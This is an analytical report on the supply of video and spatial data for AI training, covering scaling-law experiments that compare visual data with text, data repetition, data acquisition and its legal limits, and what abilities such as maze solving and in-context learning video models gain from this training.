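Ordinary video records how a scene looks but not how far away anything is or where the camera was. Data that include distances and camera positions are scarce because someone has to scan a place with a depth sensor, build a model of it by hand, or film it carefully enough for software to calculate the geometry.

DL3DV-10K, a large public collection of filmed scenes with camera positions, has 51 million frames from about 10,500 videos. At 256 tokens a frame, that is 13 billion tokens, or about as much as YouTube receives in half an hour at one frame a second. By the rule for text, the compute ceiling for 13 billion tokens is about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is a hundred times AlexNet's training compute and a ten-millionth of Grok 4's. The token count overstates the collection's variety, since each scene accounts for nearly 5,000 frames. Objaverse-XL has about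 10 million digital 3D objects, many of them simple shapes that people made for games or 3D printing.

Researchers get around the shortage by recovering 3D structure from ordinary video. When a camera moves sideways, near things shift across the picture more than distant ones. The shift in pixels is

shift = f × b / Z

where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels, b is how far the camera moved and Z is the distance to the object. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a movement of 10 centimetres, a chair one metre away shifts by 50 pixels and a wall five metres away by 10.

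Reconstruction software matches thousands of points between video frames, then solves for the camera positions and distances that best fit how the points shift. The RealEstate10K dataset contains camera positions computed this way for about 10 million frames from YouTube tours of houses for sale.

A network can also learn to estimate depth without anyone running that software first. In *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video*, Zhou, Brown and colleagues (2017) trained one network to estimate the depth of every pixel in a frame and another to estimate how the camera moved between that frame and the next. A program combined the two estimates to redraw one frame from its neighbour. The differences between the redrawn frame and the real one were used to correct both networks, so training needed no depth labels. Later systems use scarce measured depth data to train a first model,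 which then labels ordinary pictures to train a second. *Depth Anything* (2024) used a model trained on 1.5 million labelled images to label 62 million more.

Such methods greatly enlarge the supply of spatial data, but they can't use all video. A fixed camera produces no shift, and the formula doesn't hold for people or cars that move on their own. It also doesn't give absolute size. If the camera moves twice as far in a room twice as large, every shift is the same, so video from a single camera can't distinguish a doll's house from a real one unless something of known size is in view. Fei-Fei Li said that models estimate distance and size badly. A modest amount of measured data may therefore be more useful for improving those estimates than a lot more YouTube video.

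### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the best-known argument that sight offers more to learn from than text. His March 2024 version, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, has five steps.

1. A large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens of text at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it.
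2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which is 11 hours a day.
3. The optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, breaks this down into a million fibres per eye, each carrying 10 bytes a second.
4. The child has therefore taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^7, or about 10^15, bytes, some 50 times as much as the model.
5. Text is too thin a source for learning how the world works, and machines need to learn from observation as children do.

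LeCun's figure in the third step is too high. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) estimates from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. For two eyes that is 2.5 megabytes a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure, which gives the child a total of about 1.4 × 10^14 bytes. In a 2026 talk reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun put both the child's vision and all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes. His ratio of visual data to text has therefore fallen from 50 to about 1, which contradicts the article's headline.

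His new figure for text, 10^14 bytes, is also too low to cover the internet. At four bytes a token, it comes to 25 trillion tokens, which is fewer than Alibaba used to train Qwen3 and about a twentieth of the indexed web. But it is a reasonable size for a large training set, so his comparison still holds in that a child and a model take in roughly equal amounts of data.

A more serious objection is that a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision. Lex Fridman raised this with LeCun, on the grounds that language is already highly compressed. LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive and imagine, and that the physical world is much richer than anything words can express. He said you don't need words to picture a water bottle turned through 90 degrees. That is a good reason to think text leaves something out, but neither his answer nor the byte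 count shows how much.

LeCun's own research gives Fridman's objection some support. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that systems that try to predict video pixel by pixel work badly because so many of the details cannot be known in advance. On Fridman's podcast, he gave the example of a camera panning across a room. A model might expect a wall and a couch, but not the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. He wants models to discard such details and predict only a more abstract description of the scene. But the details make up a large part of the 10^14 bytes, and if a good learner discards them, they should not count as evidence of how much there is to learn.

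Le also reports the defence that video is more redundant than text, but that this kind of learning needs redundancy. The argument has some merit, because a model learns by predicting one part of its data from another, which it can do only if the parts are related. A perfectly compressed file would look like noise. Redundancy makes patterns easier to find, but it also means that a thousand hours of footage contain far less than a thousand hours' worth of distinct information.

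In tokens, however, 16,000 waking hours at one frame a second come to only about 15 billion, about a seven-hundredth of the 10^13 text tokens that LeCun assigned to a language model. People upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube in 32 minutes. If a child does learn how objects behave from so little, a good learner needs very little visual data. That supports Li's case, which requires only that visual data teach an ability, but it doesn't support the idea that video will take up vast amounts of compute.

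Children need little language as well. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay by a parent of two young children, calculates that someone who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard 105 million by the age of four, and calls even that a "ludicrously high" estimate. LeCun's 10^13 tokens contain about 70,000 times as many words. Byte counts can't show whether sight makes up the difference, as LeCun's argument suggests, or whether the brain learns more from any kind of data, with help from what evolution built in.

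Blind people offer a more direct test. *Language and Experience* (Landau and Gleitman, 1985) found that children blind from birth learned to talk much as sighted children do, and that one blind girl used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. Blind adults reason, do mathematics and find their way around cities. So a person can learn a great deal about the world without sight, which supplies nearly all of the bytes LeCun counts. Blind children do still touch, hear and move, unlike a model trained only on text, and LeCun himself says the grounding could even come from a simulated world. Defending LeCun on these grounds is reasonable, but it means giving up the argument from bandwidth, because touch and hearing carry much less data than sight.

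Children also control some of what they see. LeCun notes that infants of about eight months will throw one toy after another from a high chair and watch them fall. A model can be trained on video of the falling toys, but it has no control over the throws. Much of what robots need to learn depends on choosing actions and observing the results.

### Who can use the video

Google is in the strongest position because it owns YouTube. Omdia's analyst told Cyprus Mail that YouTube's archive is the core of the video training data for Gemini, Google's family of models. Other developers have to copy YouTube's videos or buy videos elsewhere, and copying has become harder. Zheng and colleagues report that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks computers that send it many automated requests, which they believe is partly a response to companies scraping video to train commercial models. YouTube has also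 begun replacing the delivery system that gave each video and audio stream an easily accessible address with one that downloading tools often fail to read.

Companies had already copied a good deal of video before these barriers appeared. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to get text for GPT-4. Researchers at rival companies have also trained on the pictures. Tong and colleagues at Meta, for example, used YouTube footage alongside images from Shutterstock's licensed library. Their largest comparisons used about 520 billion visual tokens. At one frame a second, that would be at most 560,000 hours of video, less than is uploaded to YouTube in a day. Technical blocks like YouTube's would hardly affect an experiment of that size, but they could stop a company from copying thousands of times as much.

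The law on training with video is less settled than the size of the archive. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025, accusing it of training on their films and reproducing their characters. In November 2025, Britain's High Court rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI, but Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The owners of professionally filmed material can best afford to sue. Their material makes up 46% of viewing time on YouTube, according to Omdia, but surely a much smaller share of the archive.

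Most of the rest belongs to people who never expected a large audience. Zheng and colleagues describe uploaders who share parts of their lives with a few friends on a public site. The researchers will share their full samples only with people who promise not to identify anyone, a promise that a developer copying such videos in bulk doesn't make. These ordinary, unedited clips may also show most clearly how people move and handle things.

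Buying footage avoids many of these problems but costs far more. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying video creators $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage. At those prices, a million hours would cost $60 million to $240 million and supply 0.9 trillion tokens at one frame a second. The video would cost hundreds of times as much as training on it. A compute-optimal run on that many tokens, using the rule for text, would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $250,000 at Grok 4's estimated cost per operation.

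Companies buy footage that the web lacks. The main example is first-person video, because few people upload hours of themselves chopping vegetables or assembling parts from that view. Ego4D, a dataset that Meta and a group of universities released in 2021, has 3,670 hours of video recorded by more than 900 people in nine countries, about as much as people upload to YouTube in seven minutes. Robotics companies and their suppliers now pay people to wear cameras while they work or do chores, mainly to get close-up views of hands.

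## Whether visual models keep improving as compute grows

A huge archive of video helps a developer with spare compute only if larger training runs on it keep producing better models. In recent experiments on images and video, the error was still falling at the largest compute budgets that researchers tried, mostly around 10^21 FLOP. The experiments give different estimates of how much more visual data a larger run needs, and therefore of how much compute a given archive can support.

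### Finding the best split of a budget

Most of these experiments use a method that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced for text. Researchers fix a compute budget and spend exactly that much on models of several sizes. With 10^20 FLOP, the 6ND rule allows 167 billion tokens for a model with 100 million parameters, 16.7 billion tokens for one with a billion, and 1.67 billion tokens for one with ten billion. The smallest model has too little capacity and the largest sees too little data, so a plot of loss against the logarithm of model size looks like a bowl. The researchers fit a parabola to the points, and its lowest point gives the best model size for that budget. They repeat this at larger budgets and fit two power laws to the results:

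N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

Because C is proportional to N × D, a and b add up to 1. If ten times the compute makes the best model three times as large, a is about 0.48 and b about 0.52. A higher b means more of any extra compute should go into data. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) sets out the same procedure but measures model size in FLOP per token, and describes the lowest loss at each budget as E + K/C^γ, where E is the irreducible loss.

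In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on about 100 million web images and 100 hours of video clips. Loss fell smoothly with compute on both. The best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grew as C^0.65 for images of 32 × 32 pixels and C^0.71 for video. These fits implied that most extra compute should go into larger models.

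*Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the earlier preference for large models to reading losses from partway through long training runs, a flaw that also affected Kaplan's early work on text. The team, at Google DeepMind, instead trained a separate model for each point. They treated every pixel as a token and found that, at the same resolution, the best model size scales as N ∝ C^0.55 and the best amount of data as D ∝ C^0.45. This contradicts the 2020 advice on how to split compute between model size and data, although the smooth fall in loss reported then has held up.

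### The case that vision needs more data

Tong and colleagues found the largest difference between visual data and text. They trained each model on both at once. For text, the models learned to predict the next token. Pictures first went through SigLIP 2, an image-recognition network whose parameters stayed fixed. The training program then mixed the picture tokens with random noise, and the models learned to predict the direction from the noise back to the picture, a method called flow matching.

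They measured the language loss on web text and the visual loss on captioned images, at compute budgets up to 10^21 FLOP. For language, a was about 0.47 and b about 0.53, close to Hoffmann's result. For vision, a was about 0.37 and b about 0.63.

This small gap has a large effect on how much data a model of a given size needs. The two power laws imply that the best amount of data grows with parameter count N as N^(b/a), or N^1.13 for language and N^1.70 for vision. The need for visual data relative to text therefore grows as N^0.57. It is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at one billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. A developer of a very large model would then have to train it on too little visual data or too much text.

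These large multiples come from comparing models of the same size. At the same compute, the ratio of visual data needed to text needed grows only as C^0.10, so it doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute.

A mixture of experts halved the gap. In models that used one-sixteenth of their experts for each token, b was 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. The gap narrowed mostly because language needed more data, while the figure for vision hardly moved. With these exponents, the relative demand at a trillion active parameters would be about 10 times as high as at a billion, instead of 51. The lower figure is the better guide because most recent large language models whose design is known are mixtures of experts.

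### Experiments that disagree

Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Adobe reached a different answer with a similar training method. In *Chimera*, they trained mixture-of-experts models to generate images (with budgets of up to 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP) and five-second video clips (up to 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP). No run went through its data more than once. They estimated the exponents in three ways, using parabolas, the best loss any model reached at each budget, and a formula fitted to all the losses.

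For images, a came out between 0.48 and 0.52, so model size and data should grow almost equally. For video it was between 0.53 and 0.56, so model size should grow slightly faster than data. Ge and colleagues suggest that video is more demanding because a model must represent the motion of objects and the camera as well as appearance. The difference between images and video is uncertain, because a ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 when they refitted the video formula on random subsets of their models. That range still excludes the 0.37 that Tong's group found for images.

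Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found no difference between text and vision. In 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, a and b were both 0.50 for each kind of data. The models predicted images one token at a time, as they did text.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, put most of the extra compute into model size for both language and pictures. They trained on plain text mixed with picture-and-text data, using 0.1 to 0.3 picture-and-text tokens for each plain text token. As that ratio rose, b for the mixed data rose from 0.31 to 0.38, while b for language stayed at about 0.35.

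| Experiment | What the model receives | b for language | b for visual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary network | Output of SigLIP 2 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Output of SigLIP 2 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Image tokens from a fixed vocabulary | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ge and colleagues, images | Compressed image patches | – | 0.48–0.51 |
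| Ge and colleagues, video | Compressed video patches | – | 0.43–0.46 |
| Yan and colleagues, 32 × 32 images | Raw pixels | – | 0.45 |
| Wu and colleagues | Image patches, with no separate encoder | 0.35 | 0.31–0.38 |

### Why the exponents differ

A training recipe can shift all of a laboratory's exponents at once, so the fairest comparison is between language and vision in the same experiment. In such comparisons, only Tong's group found that visual data clearly need to grow faster than text. Wu's group got a low b for pictures, but their b for language was also far below the usual 0.5. They took losses from points partway through longer training runs. If the learning rate schedule was set for the whole run, this would favour large models, as the 2020 method did.

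The best-supported explanation is the encoder, which determines the form in which a model receives its data. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) reports an experiment that tokenized the same books in two ways. The best model size grew with compute as C^0.66 when each token was a single character, and as C^0.44 with GPT-2's tokens, which pack several characters into one. The exponent for data, b, was 0.34 with single characters and 0.56 with GPT-2's tokens. In robot footage, too, the best model size grew faster when each image was spread over more tokens.

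The results for pictures mostly fit this pattern. SigLIP 2 learned from pictures paired with text, so its output is an abstract description of what a picture shows, which left Tong's models less low-level detail to learn. Models trained on raw pixels have to learn all of it. For classifying photographs, Yan and colleagues' projections imply a b of about 0.54 at 16 × 16 pixels and 0.35 at 64 × 64, where each pixel carries less information of its own.

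The best split also depends on the model's task. At 32 × 32 pixels, Yan's group found a b of 0.44 for classifying photographs and 0.51 for completing a picture from its top half. At 10^24 FLOP, they project that completion would need about four times as many images as classification, so no single split would be best for a model meant to do both.

Ge's group repeated their image experiment with a single learning rate for every model size, instead of adjusting it as the models grew. This raised *a* from about 0.5 to almost 0.59, a shift nearly as large as the gap between language and vision in Tong's ordinary networks. The single rate favoured large models, but a recipe that suited small ones better would push *a* down instead. Tuning errors could therefore explain some of the disagreement in either direction.

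Tong and colleagues estimated their visual exponent from captioned images, although their training data also included video. Khandelwal and colleagues used at most 25 billion tokens in their vision-only runs, and they warn that their numbers probably depend on the tokenizer, the objective and the quality of the data.

Vision probably has no single exponent. For video, Ge's range of 0.43 to 0.46 is the better guide because Ge's group measured video directly and tuned each model size properly. Tong's 0.63 is a reasonable upper estimate for a model that works with abstract descriptions of frames.

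### How fast the error falls

Ge's group fitted the same kind of formula that Hoffmann used for text:

Images: L = 0.126 + 5.28/N^0.315 + 33.8/D^0.336

Video: L = 0.124 + 8.07/N^0.330 + 145.2/D^0.394

If model size (N) and the amount of data (D) grow in the best proportion, the avoidable loss, meaning the part above the constant, falls with compute (C) as C^−0.16 for images and C^−0.18 for video. Ten times the compute then removes about 31% of the avoidable loss for images and 34% for video. Hoffmann's exponents give 30% for text. Khandelwal's experiments give 44% for vision and 32% for text. By this measure, visual models improve with compute at least as fast as language models.

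The total loss falls much more slowly. At the largest image budget in the *Chimera* experiments, the formula gives a loss of 0.138, of which 0.126 is irreducible. Much of the irreducible part comes from the training method, which adds random noise that no network can completely separate from the picture.

Reducing a visual model's loss can still matter when little of it remains. Henighan and colleagues found that billion-parameter models had almost nothing left to learn from pictures shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. But when they took models trained on 32 × 32 pictures and fine-tuned them to classify photographs, larger models kept doing better even after the loss on predicting pixels had nearly levelled off.

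The best test on real video uses driving footage. In *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained more than 200 models, with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, on 5,500 hours of footage from cars in 28 countries. From these they predicted that a model with 9 billion parameters would reach a loss of 0.0753. When they trained it, it reached 0.0781, the lowest of all their models and within 4% of the forecast. They had to cut the learning rate early in the run to keep it stable, which may explain why the loss was higher than predicted. In their formula, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, close to the figures for *Chimera*.

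More text is a poor substitute for the visual data in such runs. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained language models first on text and then on pictures with captions. For lowering the loss on captions, a token of text was worth only 0.013 of a token of captioned pictures. The result was very different for web documents with pictures placed among long passages of text. There, a token of plain text was worth 1.34 tokens of the documents themselves, probably because most of what the model had to predict was ordinary prose. (A lower loss may not bring new abilities, either: Liew and colleagues saw no matching gains on their vision tests.)

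### Going through the same pictures again

Khandelwal's group also measured the value of repeating visual data. They trained on 5 billion visual tokens for up to five passes and fitted the value of each pass with the kind of formula that Muennighoff and colleagues had used for text. The constant R* was 1.00 for vision, against about 15 for text. At 1.00, the second pass is worth 63% as much as a pass over new data, the third 23% and the fifth 3%. However many times a dataset is repeated, training on it is worth at most one pass over twice as much new data.

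If that is right, repetition can double the effective size of a visual dataset, which raises its compute ceiling fourfold when b is 0.50. More recent work suggests that repetition roughly triples the effective size of a text dataset, so the real gap between text and vision is probably much smaller than the two values of R* suggest.

The driving experiments gave a far more favourable result. Besnier and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model on 12.5 million short clips, counting repeats, and varied the amount of distinct footage the clips came from. The loss was 0.0939 with all 5,500 hours of footage and 0.0980 with only 55 hours, repeated nearly 200 times. It rose sharply only when they cut the footage to 5.5 hours and repeated it about 2,000 times.

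The paper calls repetition below about 200 passes harmless, which is a little generous. By its own formula for model size, making the model 40% smaller would have caused about the same rise, from 0.0939 to 0.0980. Still, using a hundredth of the footage did surprisingly little damage.

Several differences could explain why one group found a limit of two passes and the other found almost no limit. In flow matching, the training program adds different noise to a clip each time, so the model never gets exactly the same problem twice. Diffusion language models can make many passes over text for a similar reason. Khandelwal's models predicted the same tokens on every pass. They were also mixtures of experts with up to 8.3 billion parameters, and both larger size and that design make the data easier to memorise. Besnier's group expect larger models to need new footage sooner. For a very large video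 model trained by flow matching, the useful number of passes is probably well above two but may not reach 200.

### Why needing more data can mean taking up less compute

If visual models need more data, training a model of a given size takes more compute. For example, training a trillion-parameter model on 51 times as much data takes 51 times as much compute. But developers can choose the size of the model, so how well visual data can take up compute depends on how much compute a given archive can support.

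None of these groups calculated that, but it follows from their exponents. If D ∝ C^b, then the compute ceiling of a dataset grows as

C ∝ D^(1/b)

With Tong's b of 0.63 for vision, ten times as much data supports about 39 times as much compute (10^(1/0.63)). With the b of 0.53 for language, it supports about 77 times as much. Vision's need for data grows faster with compute, so a vision model uses up a given increase in data sooner, and the ceiling on its compute rises more slowly than it does for language.

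The exponents show only how fast the ceiling grows, so estimating an actual amount of video requires a starting point. At 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, the best model under Ge's formula for video has 1.4 billion parameters and is trained on 111 billion tokens. Each token covers a patch 16 pixels wide over four frames. Video at 320 × 180 pixels and 16 frames a second therefore produces 900 tokens a second, and 111 billion tokens are about 34,000 hours. The table scales that run up to Grok 4's training compute and then to a thousand times that, using three values of b.

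| b | Compute supported by ten times the data | Video for a run of Grok 4's size | Video for a thousand times as much compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.456 (Ge's formula for video) | 156 times | 14 million hours | 330 million hours |
| 0.50 (Khandelwal's value for vision) | 100 times | 25 million hours | 790 million hours |
| 0.63 (Tong's value for vision) | 39 times | 138 million hours | 11 billion hours |

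All of YouTube is about 2.5 billion hours, or 490 million after a filter that discards 80%. The filtered archive would be enough for a run of Grok 4's size in every row. For the thousandfold increase, it is enough only with the lowest exponent, and with the highest it would be less than a twentieth of what is needed. The hours in the right-hand column are very rough, because they extend the trend to about 500 million times the compute of the original run and assume a single pass and a low resolution. Even so, they show that the disputed value of b matters little for the next few years but a great deal after that.

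A method may be able to take up a lot of compute because it is inefficient. Yan's group projects that next-pixel prediction could take up 10^24 FLOP with only half a billion images of 64 × 64 pixels, fewer than a tenth of those listed in LAION-5B. The group concludes that compute is the bottleneck and that images are plentiful. The projected model would classify about 85% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but the group also reports that two established methods get comparable results with 2 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a few thousand times less. Most of the compute for next-pixel prediction would therefore go to learning things that another method learns with far less.

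Better designs keep reducing the compute needed for video too. In a test at Adobe, the *Chimera* design needed about a seventh of the compute to reach the same loss as a model built like the video generator Wan 2.1. A developer can use the saved compute for a larger run and get a better model, but one who wants only a certain quality of video will need less compute each year.

### The distance to the largest runs

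Grok 4's training took about 500,000 times as much compute as the largest budget in Tong's experiments, and over 200,000 times as much as the largest in Ge's. The first ratio is almost as large as the one between the training compute of GPT-3 and AlexNet.

Researchers have checked only much shorter extrapolations. Yan's group trained a model with five times their largest earlier budget. They predicted that it would classify 46.39% of photographs correctly, and the result was 46.41%. Besnier's group tested their forecast on a 9-billion-parameter model, eight times as large as any they had used to make it. Khandelwal's group tested their formula on a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but only 7.5 billion of those tokens were visual.

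Developers have followed the trend for text much further. Llama 3.1 405B took about 38,000 times as much compute as the largest budget in Tong's experiments. Visual models might follow an equally long trend, but the instability of the 9-billion-parameter driving model shows that a recipe can stop working as models grow. Based on the checked forecasts, visual error will probably keep falling as compute grows another tenfold, and perhaps a hundredfold. Beyond that, the main reason to expect further improvement is that language models kept improving.

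## Whether training on video yields useful abilities

The last of the six premises is that training on visual data gives models abilities that people want. Video might improve a model's vision, its predictions of physical events, and its language and reasoning, or teach it things that no amount of text could. So far, researchers have found clear gains in vision and almost none in language. Physical prediction is improving, but models can still generate convincing clips that show the wrong outcome.

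### Lower error and correct answers

A video model's training error covers the whole picture, but users may care about only a small part of it. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which that part is easy to check. Each video starts with a solved 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube and shows nine turns of its faces. The model receives the first frame and the list of turns, and generates the other 80 frames. A fixed camera shows three faces, so 12 of the 24 coloured stickers are out of sight between turns. Turns can move stickers out of view and back again, so the model has to keep track of the ones the camera doesn't show.

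Models of seven sizes were each trained on up to 8 million videos, with no video repeated. A frame counted as correct only if all 12 visible stickers had the right colour after a turn. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, got 83.7% of frames right after 3.14 PF-days of training. It generated the video in short steps. Models that generated the whole clip at once did not get all nine frames right in any test video.

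The models learned to draw a cube long before they learned to colour it correctly. A model with 270 million parameters drew good cubes after 0.034 PF-days, but in the researchers' example it needed 17 times as much compute to get every visible sticker right after four turns. In a separate test, a model of similar size made the correct ninth turn in 80.6% of videos but showed the correct stickers afterwards in only 0.3%.

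For any one model, lower error generally meant more correct frames, but this did not hold across models of different sizes. After 1.5 million training videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower error than one with 70 million parameters, yet it got 3.67% of frames right, compared with 41% for the smaller model. The scaling laws for video predict this kind of error, so a developer can't use them alone to estimate how much compute an ability needs.

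It was no easier to forecast accuracy directly. Guo and colleagues fitted a power law relating the share of wrong frames to compute. Using the middle third of their best results, they projected that 98% accuracy would take about 420,000 PF-days, or 7% of Grok 4's training compute, but using the final third, they projected 24 PF-days. They present both numbers as illustrations, and the two differ too much to be useful for planning a training run.

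Learning the same puzzle from symbols takes little compute. Guo and colleagues gave the sticker colours as a list to networks with 2.8 million parameters, kept the same three faces hidden, and tested the networks on sequences of 20 moves. One network passed 90% with about as much training compute as AlexNet.

| Model | Parameters | Moves | Training compute (PF-days) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
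| Video | 1 billion | 9 | 3.14 | 83.7%, averaged over the moves |
| Video | 550 million | 9 | 1.33 | 67.1%, averaged over the moves |
| Video with sticker predictions | 20 million | 9 | 0.0445 | 67.3%, averaged over the moves |
| Symbols, one move at a time | 2.8 million | 20 | 0.008 | 94.0% after the last move |
| Symbols, all moves at once | 2.8 million | 20 | 0.0004 | 99.9% after the last move |

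The billion-parameter video model used roughly 400 to 8,000 times as much compute as the symbolic models, but the symbolic models had to follow more moves and were scored more strictly. The video model's score was an average over nine moves, including the easy early ones. However, the video model also had to draw a moving cube. The symbolic models went through their 100,000 training sequences dozens of times, and the researchers only roughly estimated the compute those models used. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the video model's compute went into something other than the logic of the cube.

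Much of the difficulty came from the cube's hidden faces. Adding views that showed all six faces raised one model's frame accuracy from 34.7% to 93.4%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 20-million-parameter video model to predict the sticker colours as well, and fed its predictions back into the video generator. Its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3% on the same 3 million videos. A video model without these predictions needed 30 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. The method depends on someone knowing which symbols matter, which is easy for a cube but much harder for a scene such as a kitchen.

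### Language gains little from video

Tong and colleagues tested whether training on visual data changes how well a model predicts text. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. They then measured perplexity (e raised to the loss), which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The model trained with plain video had slightly better perplexity on unseen web text than the model trained on text alone. On a collection of notes unlike the training text, every mixture of text and visual data did slightly worse than text alone. Captioned images did the most harm, which the researchers attribute to the unusual wording of captions.

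Adding video therefore left text prediction about as good as before, but doubled the number of training tokens. By the 6ND rule, the visual half took about 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula suggests that another 520 billion tokens of new text would have cut the loss by about 0.04, and perplexity by about 4%. A developer who wants better language ability would do better to train on any unused text first. Once the text runs out, the developer could add video without much harm, though these results give little reason to expect it to improve language ability.

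Language helps vision much more than vision helps language. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, measured the transfer in both directions. The researchers kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. The models got better at every group of visual questions and at generating images, including images generated without a text prompt. When the researchers kept the text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of image generation, language scores rose and fell only slightly. Training models to caption images made language slightly worse.

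The researchers also tried visual data of different complexity. The table shows the change in text perplexity compared with a model trained only on text. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Visual data added to the text | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain coloured rectangles | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Training on plain rectangles helped more than training on any real footage, even though rectangles contain nothing about the world that could help a model predict text. A small improvement in perplexity after visual training is therefore poor evidence that the model learned anything about what the pictures show. The researchers' explanation is that simple visual tasks bring some general benefit, while complex ones also use up limited network capacity that language needs.

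The tiny loss from video in this study also conflicts with the tiny gain that Tong and colleagues found. Tong's group used about ten times as much text, and the two groups' clips came from different collections. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The models used only about 1.5 billion parameters per token, and neither group tested mathematics or programming. A much larger model might get more from video, but these experiments are too weak a basis for planning on it.

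### Better vision, and some tasks nobody trained for

Visual training does help models answer questions about pictures. Tong and colleagues took the model trained only on text and another trained on text, video, captioned images and clips labelled with actions, then fine-tuned both on the same visual questions. The model with visual pretraining had a higher average score across 16 tests with each of the several image-encoding methods they used.

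Some of the benefit may come simply from varied data. In a smaller experiment, Tong's group trained models on 20 billion tokens of visual questions plus 80 billion tokens of another kind of data. Adding video gave better results than training on 100 billion tokens of visual questions alone, but so did adding captioned images or plain text. The group found a similar pattern in a navigation task, where video helped most.

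Learning to generate pictures can also give a model knowledge that it cannot use straight away. The Meta and Oxford researchers used computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes and removed one concept at a time from part of the training. For example, a model that learned to draw yellow objects without ever getting a caption or question about yellow failed questions about yellow objects. But once the researchers put such questions back, it learned to answer them faster than a model that had never trained on yellow at all. Across the colours and shapes tested, accuracy during this relearning averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher.

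This favours Li's argument more than Johnson's. If visual pretraining leaves a model ready to learn about shape from a few thousand further steps, it can be valuable without taking up much compute. But the result comes from an artificial world with a handful of colours and shapes. For size, number and position, training on questions helped models draw these concepts, while learning to draw them mostly didn't help with the questions.

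Large commercial video models can do more surprising things. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, with no extra training for the task. To find the edges in a photograph, they asked for a video in which the edges turn into black outlines and everything else fades away. To solve a maze, they asked for a video of a red circle sliding along the white path to a green one. They tried 62 kinds of task informally and took more careful measurements on seven.

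With ten attempts per maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5 × 5 mazes at least once. Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier, solved 14%. On edge detection, Veo 3's best attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program. Allowing ten attempts makes the model look more useful than it is, because a user who doesn't know the answer has to work out which attempt is right.

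A language model also rewrites each instruction before it reaches Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably supplied the answers to some puzzles, such as Sudoku. To check whether a language model could also have solved the mazes, they gave the same images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't solve them reliably. Gemini did better when they typed out the mazes as text, beating Veo 3 on small mazes but doing worse than it on 9 × 9 ones. Both systems are now more than a year old, so the comparison is weak evidence of which kind of model is ahead today.

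A follow-up with newer models tested whether they could learn from worked examples in the prompt, as language models do. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, invented a colour change that was unlikely to be in anyone's training data:

new red = 255 − blue, new green = green, new blue = (red + 128) mod 256

With only a written description of this rule, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 had about as much error as if it had left the picture unchanged. Adding one example lowered its error on still images in 31 of 32 prompt layouts, and using four examples instead of one lowered it further in 28. However, an example that showed only the finished picture helped nearly as much as a before-and-after pair. The model may therefore have learned mostly what an answer looks like from the first example, and learned the rule itself more slowly.

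Omni and a second model, Seedance 2.5, also used examples well in practical tasks such as finding body joints, following an object through a clip and estimating which way surfaces face. Examples helped less with estimating depth. On 50 visual reasoning tasks, they reduced the error only slightly, and on some other tasks, too many examples made results worse because the models mixed them up.

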